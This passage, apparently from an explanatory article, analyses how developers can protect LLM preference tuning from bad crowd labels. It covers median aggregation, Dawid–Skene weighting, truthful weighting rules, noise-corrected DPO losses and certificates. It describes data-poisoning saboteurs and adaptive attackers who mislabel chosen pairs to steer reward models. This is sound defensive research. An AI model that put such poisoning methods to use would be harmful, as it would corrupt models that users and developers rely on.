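where d is the number of features. (The formula leaves out constants, logarithms and a factor for how well the pairs cover the best model's answers.) Having four times as many contributors halves the first term, but each of them then has to provide 16 times as many labels just to keep the second from growing. An open crowd, with many people who each submit a few labels, is therefore close to the worst case for this guarantee.

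The proof also relies on the median approaching the average as the crowd grows, which doesn't happen if opinions are lopsided. If 70% of people give length a weight of −1 and 30% give it 5, the average is 0.8 but the median is −1. The method would then favour short answers, although long ones would benefit people more in total.

A median protects against some saboteurs whom money wouldn't deter, because one account can't move it far, however much its owner would gain. But someone who controls more than half of the accounts can set it to anything. The guarantee also assumes that a liar labels consistently, as if following some false set of weights. If someone labels honestly except on 300 carefully selected pairs, their labels may not fit any set of weights, so the proof may not cover attacks like those that Wu and colleagues tested.

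## Can training limit the damage from bad feedback that gets through?

A developer who has already paid for bad labels can still limit the harm they do, most simply by collecting several labels for each pair and going with the majority. Suppose honest contributors side with the general opinion 75% of the time and a fifth of all labels are random. A single label then matches the general opinion 70% of the time, the majority of three labels 78%, and the majority of five 84%. The majority of three honest labels would also reach 84%, so the developer needs two extra labels per pair to make up for the random ones.

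Labeling each pair several times leaves less money for new pairs. A budget of 100,000 labels covers 100,000 pairs once, or 20,000 pairs five times. A reward model already pools evidence from similar pairs, so labeling more pairs may well be the better use of the budget.

Using majority verdicts also exaggerates the strength of people's preferences. If people split 70–30 on a pair, the majority of five picks the favourite 84% of the time. A reward model trained on such verdicts learns a score gap of 1.64, whereas one trained on all five votes learns the correct gap of 0.85. Repeated labels are still useful because they let the developer compare contributors with one another.

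### Estimating who is reliable

In 1979 the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method for estimating people's accuracy when nobody knows the right answers. For a choice between two answers in shuffled order, a simple version works like this:

1. Take the majority label on each pair as a first guess at the right answer.
2. Estimate each contributor's accuracy, a, as the share of their labels that match these answers.
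3. Work out the right answers again, this time giving each vote the weight ln(a / (1 − a)).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle, counting an uncertain answer in proportion to its probability.

An accuracy of 90% gives a weight of 2.2, an accuracy of 75% gives 1.1, and an accuracy of 50% gives zero.

Suppose two careful contributors, each right 90% of the time, and a guesser all label the same several thousand pairs. At first the guesser matches the majority 59% of the time, because the guesser's vote decides whenever the careful two disagree. The guesser therefore gets a weight of 0.36, and the others get 2.3 each. With so little weight, the guesser's vote no longer settles those disagreements, so the next estimate of the guesser's accuracy falls to 52% and the weight to 0.08. After one more round, the estimate is 50.4% and the weight is 0.02.

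These estimates need many labels from each person. After only ten labels, about one guesser in six gets at least seven right and so receives a weight of 0.85 or more.

The method also treats agreement as evidence of accuracy, which is a mistake when contributors copy each other. If three accounts submit the same chatbot's labels and two honest people label the same pairs, the three accounts always form the majority. The method then estimates the accounts' accuracy at 100% and each honest person's accuracy as the rate at which they agree with the chatbot. Shugang Hao and Lingjie Duan prove in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* that a worker can deliberately increase the weight given to their feedback this way. In their example, all the other workers give the same answer, and a worker who privately doubts it looks more reliable by giving it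 too.

### Ignoring extreme scores

When contributors give ratings instead of choosing between two answers, the developer can use the median, which a few extreme ratings hardly move. Tian, Ding and colleagues tested this in *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* (2026) with five programs that scored 2,000 machine-written answers from 0 to 10. One of the programs tended to give better answers lower scores. They measured quality by how many words an answer shared with a reference answer. The mean of the five scores correlated with this measure at 0.58, and the median at 0.75.

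Another method gives each program a trust weight, which rises when the program's score is within 5 points of the consensus and falls otherwise. This is a very lenient test on a 10-point scale. The program that scored backwards was about 2 points from the consensus on average, so it would usually have gained trust too. In simulated attacks, the trust weights did no better than the plain mean.

The median stops helping once most of the scorers are attackers. Tian and colleagues simulated a network in which four of the five scoring programs deliberately lowered their scores. Payments to the computers that wrote the answers fell by 57% under the median and by 52% under the mean. Three of the five programs scored each answer, so at least two of the three were always attackers and could usually determine the median.

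The median is the same as the majority vote when raters choose between two answers, so it adds no protection to ordinary preference labels.

### Waiting for the truth

A platform can avoid relying on agreement if it eventually learns the right answer. Hao and Duan designed a weighting rule for such cases, for example when drivers report whether a road is congested and road sensors later settle the question. In each round, workers state how probable they think each answer is. The platform trains the language model with DPO on the weighted average of their reports. Once it knows the truth, it updates every worker's weight:

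new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error)

The error is the difference between the reported probability and the outcome (1 or 0). The step size α is (2/3) × √(2 ln N / T) for N workers and T rounds, which gives 0.053 for 5 workers and 500 rounds.

When weights are based on squared error, workers get the highest expected weight by reporting honestly. A worker who thinks congestion is 60% likely can expect a squared error of 0.24 by reporting 60%, 0.25 by reporting 50%, and 0.40 by reporting 100%. Other reasonable-looking rules can reward exaggeration. Suppose the weight is 1 if the report is within 0.2 of the outcome, one half if it is within 0.5, and zero otherwise. The same worker then expects a weight of 0.3 by reporting 60% and 0.6 by reporting 80%.

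Hao and Duan measure success by regret, which is the platform's total squared error minus the error it would have made by relying on the best single worker from the start. They prove that with N workers and T rounds, regret is at most 3 × √(T ln N / 2). For 5 workers, this limit is 60 over 500 rounds, or 0.12 per round, and 602 over 50,000 rounds, or 0.012 per round. The average shrinks towards zero because the limit on the total grows only with the square root of the number of rounds. They also prove that the average regret of Dawid and Skene's approach, and of the median, need not shrink.

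The proof covers honest reporting, but not effort. Suppose the platform pays workers in proportion to their weight for 500 rounds. A careful worker whose reports are typically off by 0.1 earns the equivalent of 439 rounds at full weight. Someone who reports 50% every time, without looking at the items, earns the equivalent of 75. That is much less, but a guesser with no costs still makes money, and could make more by opening a new account whenever the weight gets low.

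Starting newcomers at a low weight would prevent this, but good newcomers would then take a long time to catch up. Under the paper's formula, a newcomer who starts at a tenth of an established worker's weight may need 430 of the 500 rounds to overtake that worker, even with an average squared error that is lower by 0.1.

Hao and Duan tested the rule on GPT-2, a small, old language model, which they trained to classify a radio channel as busy or idle. The rule did better than five other ways of combining reports. However, the reports came from recorded radio measurements, not from paid people choosing between two pieces of writing. The score also counted only the questions that the original model got wrong and the tuned model got right, so it ignored any that the model got wrong only after tuning.

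The rule tolerates some errors in the later evidence. If the platform gets the truth wrong 5% of the time, the average regret rises by at most 0.10 per round. But Hao and Duan point out that ordinary crowd work rarely has such evidence. A developer can run a program to see whether it works, but no later event settles which of two poems is better. The developer could ask another reader and treat that reader's choice as the outcome, but contributors would then earn weight by forecasting other people's tastes instead of reporting their own.

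### Correcting the loss for random flips

Many preference datasets have one label per pair and no later evidence, so developers have also tried changing the training loss. Let L(chosen, rejected) be the ordinary DPO loss for a record, and L(rejected, chosen) the loss for the same record with the two answers swapped. For a flip rate e, the corrected loss is

((1 − e) × L(chosen, rejected) − e × L(rejected, chosen)) / (1 − 2e)

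Suppose the model correctly scores the better answer 2 points higher, and e is 10%. The ordinary loss is 0.13 for a correct record and 2.13 for a flipped one. The corrected loss is −0.12 for the correct record and 2.38 for the flipped one. If 10% of records are flipped, the corrected loss averages 0.9 × (−0.12) + 0.1 × 2.38 = 0.13, the same as the ordinary loss on clean data. This works at any flip rate below one half, because the two terms for the wrong order cancel:

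average = ((1 − e)² − e²) × L(better, worse) / (1 − 2e) = L(better, worse)

The correction can't recover the information that random labels replaced. Dividing by 1 − 2e, where e is the flip rate, magnifies the chance differences between records. In the example, the loss on a single record typically differs from the average by 0.75 at a flip rate of 10%, by 4.9 at 40%, and by about 10 at 45%. The developer still needs about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels as with clean data, or 25 times at a flip rate of 40%.

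With a single label per pair, the corrected loss can also make memorisation worse, because the corrected loss for a record keeps falling without limit as the model becomes more confident, whereas the ordinary loss levels off near zero.

The developer also has to know the flip rate. Suppose honest people split 70–30 on a pair and the true flip rate is 10%. Training with the correct rate recovers the 70–30 split, but training with an assumed rate of 30% turns it into 90–10. The developer can roughly estimate the flip rate from gold questions or repeated pairs, but not from the agreement rate alone.

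The correction assumes that every label is equally likely to flip, regardless of the answers. Suppose honest people don't care about length, but a fifth of labels come from guessers who always pick the shorter answer. The flip rate is then 10%, and shorter answers win 60% of the time. Correcting for the flips raises that figure to 62.5%, because the formula widens every margin, including the one the guessers created. This may partly explain why a noise-resistant loss fell below chance when Cho and colleagues flipped 20% of labels in favour of shorter answers.

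### Tests of corrected losses

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, propose a loss that doesn't fall without limit. If Δ is the score of the chosen answer minus the score of the rejected one, it is

−ln((exp(Δ) + a) / (exp(Δ) + 1)), where a = e / (1 − e)

Apart from a constant, this is the ordinary loss for a model in which some labels are flipped. It greatly reduces the influence of labels that contradict the model's scores. With e set to 20%, it reduces the push from 0.88 to 0.23 when the model scores the rejected answer 2 points higher than the chosen one, and from 0.99 to 0.02 when the gap is 5 points.

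The researchers tested it on two datasets, Anthropic's HH and TL;DR, which contains summaries of Reddit posts. They flipped 20% or 40% of the labels at random, which corresponds to 40% or 80% of the labels being random. They trained Llama-3.2-3B on each version, and GPT-5 compared its answers with those of the same model before preference tuning. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the tuned model won.

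| Loss | HH, none flipped | HH, 20% | HH, 40% | TL;DR, none flipped | TL;DR, 20% | TL;DR, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 85.4 | 80.4 | 69.8 | 72.2 | 64.6 | 56.1 |
| Corrected DPO (rDPO) | 88.0 | 89.3 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 83.5 | 77.3 |
| Dr.DPO | 88.2 | 88.2 | 81.6 | 86.8 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| New loss (UDPO) | 90.8 | 90.4 | 85.6 | 86.3 | 85.3 | 77.2 |

When 40% of the labels were flipped, ordinary DPO dropped about 16 points on each dataset, while the new loss dropped 5 on HH and 9 on TL;DR. Dr.DPO, another loss meant to resist noise, beat the new loss by almost 6 points on the noisiest version of TL;DR. Most of the benefit seems to come from using some kind of noise-resistant loss, rather than from which one is used.

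These losses also beat ordinary DPO when the researchers hadn't flipped any labels. Wang and colleagues attribute this to noise already in the data. The shape of the losses may also help for reasons unrelated to noise, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

Separate reward models benefited less consistently. In one test, a reward model scored 20 answers, and GPT-5 compared the top-scoring one with the language model's usual answer. With Qwen-3-1.7B and 40% of HH's labels flipped, an ordinary reward model's choice won only 43.9% of comparisons, so the developer would have done better without it. The corrected loss raised this to 52.1%, and the new loss to 58.2%. On UltraFeedback, with no added flips and larger models, the corrected loss raised the win rate from 54.3% to 63.9% for Qwen-3-8B but lowered it from 68.9% to 63.6% for Llama-3.1-8B. The new loss improved both.

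The researchers tuned the settings of every method, and a developer who has to guess the flip rate may do worse. They also flipped labels uniformly at random, which is a good model of raters who answer at random. Raters who guess using a shortcut, or saboteurs who choose which pairs to mislabel, would be a much harder test.

### Proven limits on an attack

Some researchers calculate a certificate, which is a proven upper limit on the damage that any attack of a given size can do. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) calculate one for an attacker who watches the model as it learns and chooses each bad example accordingly. They assume that each new example comes from the attacker with a fixed probability.

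An average rating shows why such a limit can exist. Suppose a platform moves its estimate slightly towards each new rating, and no rating can be more than 3 points from the true average. Attackers who supply 5% of the ratings can shift the estimate by at most 5% × 3 = 0.15 points in the long run, even if they adapt their ratings as the estimate changes. For models that classify examples, Bose and colleagues find the limit by solving an optimisation problem. They then choose the learning rate and a penalty on large weights to balance ordinary accuracy against the limit.

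Bose and colleagues ran tests on images in which attackers supplied 1% to 5% of the examples, and the attacks they tried always did less damage than the limit allowed. They also tried a simple reward model on helpfulness and correctness scores from the HelpSteer dataset. The model only gave weights to features from BERT, an older language model, and badly chosen settings left it much more vulnerable. They leave deep networks, which developers use as reward models in practice, to future work.

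A certificate for average performance also gives little protection against a saboteur who targets one subject, such as vaccines. The developer would need a separate certificate for each subject it wants to protect.

*Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF*, by Yang, Lyu and colleagues, offers a defence for models that keep learning from new comparisons. The defence assumes that an attacker can change only a limited number of comparisons and that the developer knows the limit. Developers rarely know it in an open crowd, where one person can run many accounts.

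### When the unusual contributor is honest

Methods that reduce the influence of unusual labels can also suppress the preferences of honest people with unusual tastes. Suppose half of all pairs differ in factual accuracy and the other half differ in length. On the factual pairs, everyone picks the right answer 90% of the time. On the length pairs, 70% of contributors prefer short answers and 30% prefer long ones, and each person follows their own preference 90% of the time.

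If enough people label each pair, Dawid and Skene's method takes the short answer as correct on nearly every pair where the choice depends on length. Someone who likes short answers then has an estimated accuracy of 90% and a weight of 2.2. Someone who likes long answers agrees with the method on 90% of the factual pairs and 10% of the length pairs. That averages 50%, so their weight is zero, the same as a guesser's.

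On pairs decided by length, short answers won 66% of the time in the original labels but win 90% of the time after weighting, so the model wrongly learns that almost nobody wants a long answer. The weighting also discards the factual judgements of 30% of the crowd, which were as good as anyone else's.

Corrected losses can do the same without knowing who the contributors are. Wang and colleagues recommend setting the assumed flip rate high enough to cover any likely noise, and prove that their loss still leads to the right answer if the data are cleaner than assumed. But the proof assumes every pair has a truly better answer that all unbiased people would choose. If honest people split 70–30 on a pair and nobody guesses, assuming a 30% flip rate makes the model treat the favourite as everyone's choice. A high setting is therefore safer for questions of fact than for questions of taste. GPT-5's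 verdicts wouldn't reveal this problem, because a single judge can't represent both groups of readers.

Developers can reduce the harm by estimating reliability only on questions that have a right answer, then counting each reliable person's tastes in full. In the example, people who like long answers would score 90% on the factual pairs and keep their votes on length, while guessers would score 50% and lose theirs. Showing some pairs twice also helps, because people with unusual tastes repeat their choices more often than guessers do.
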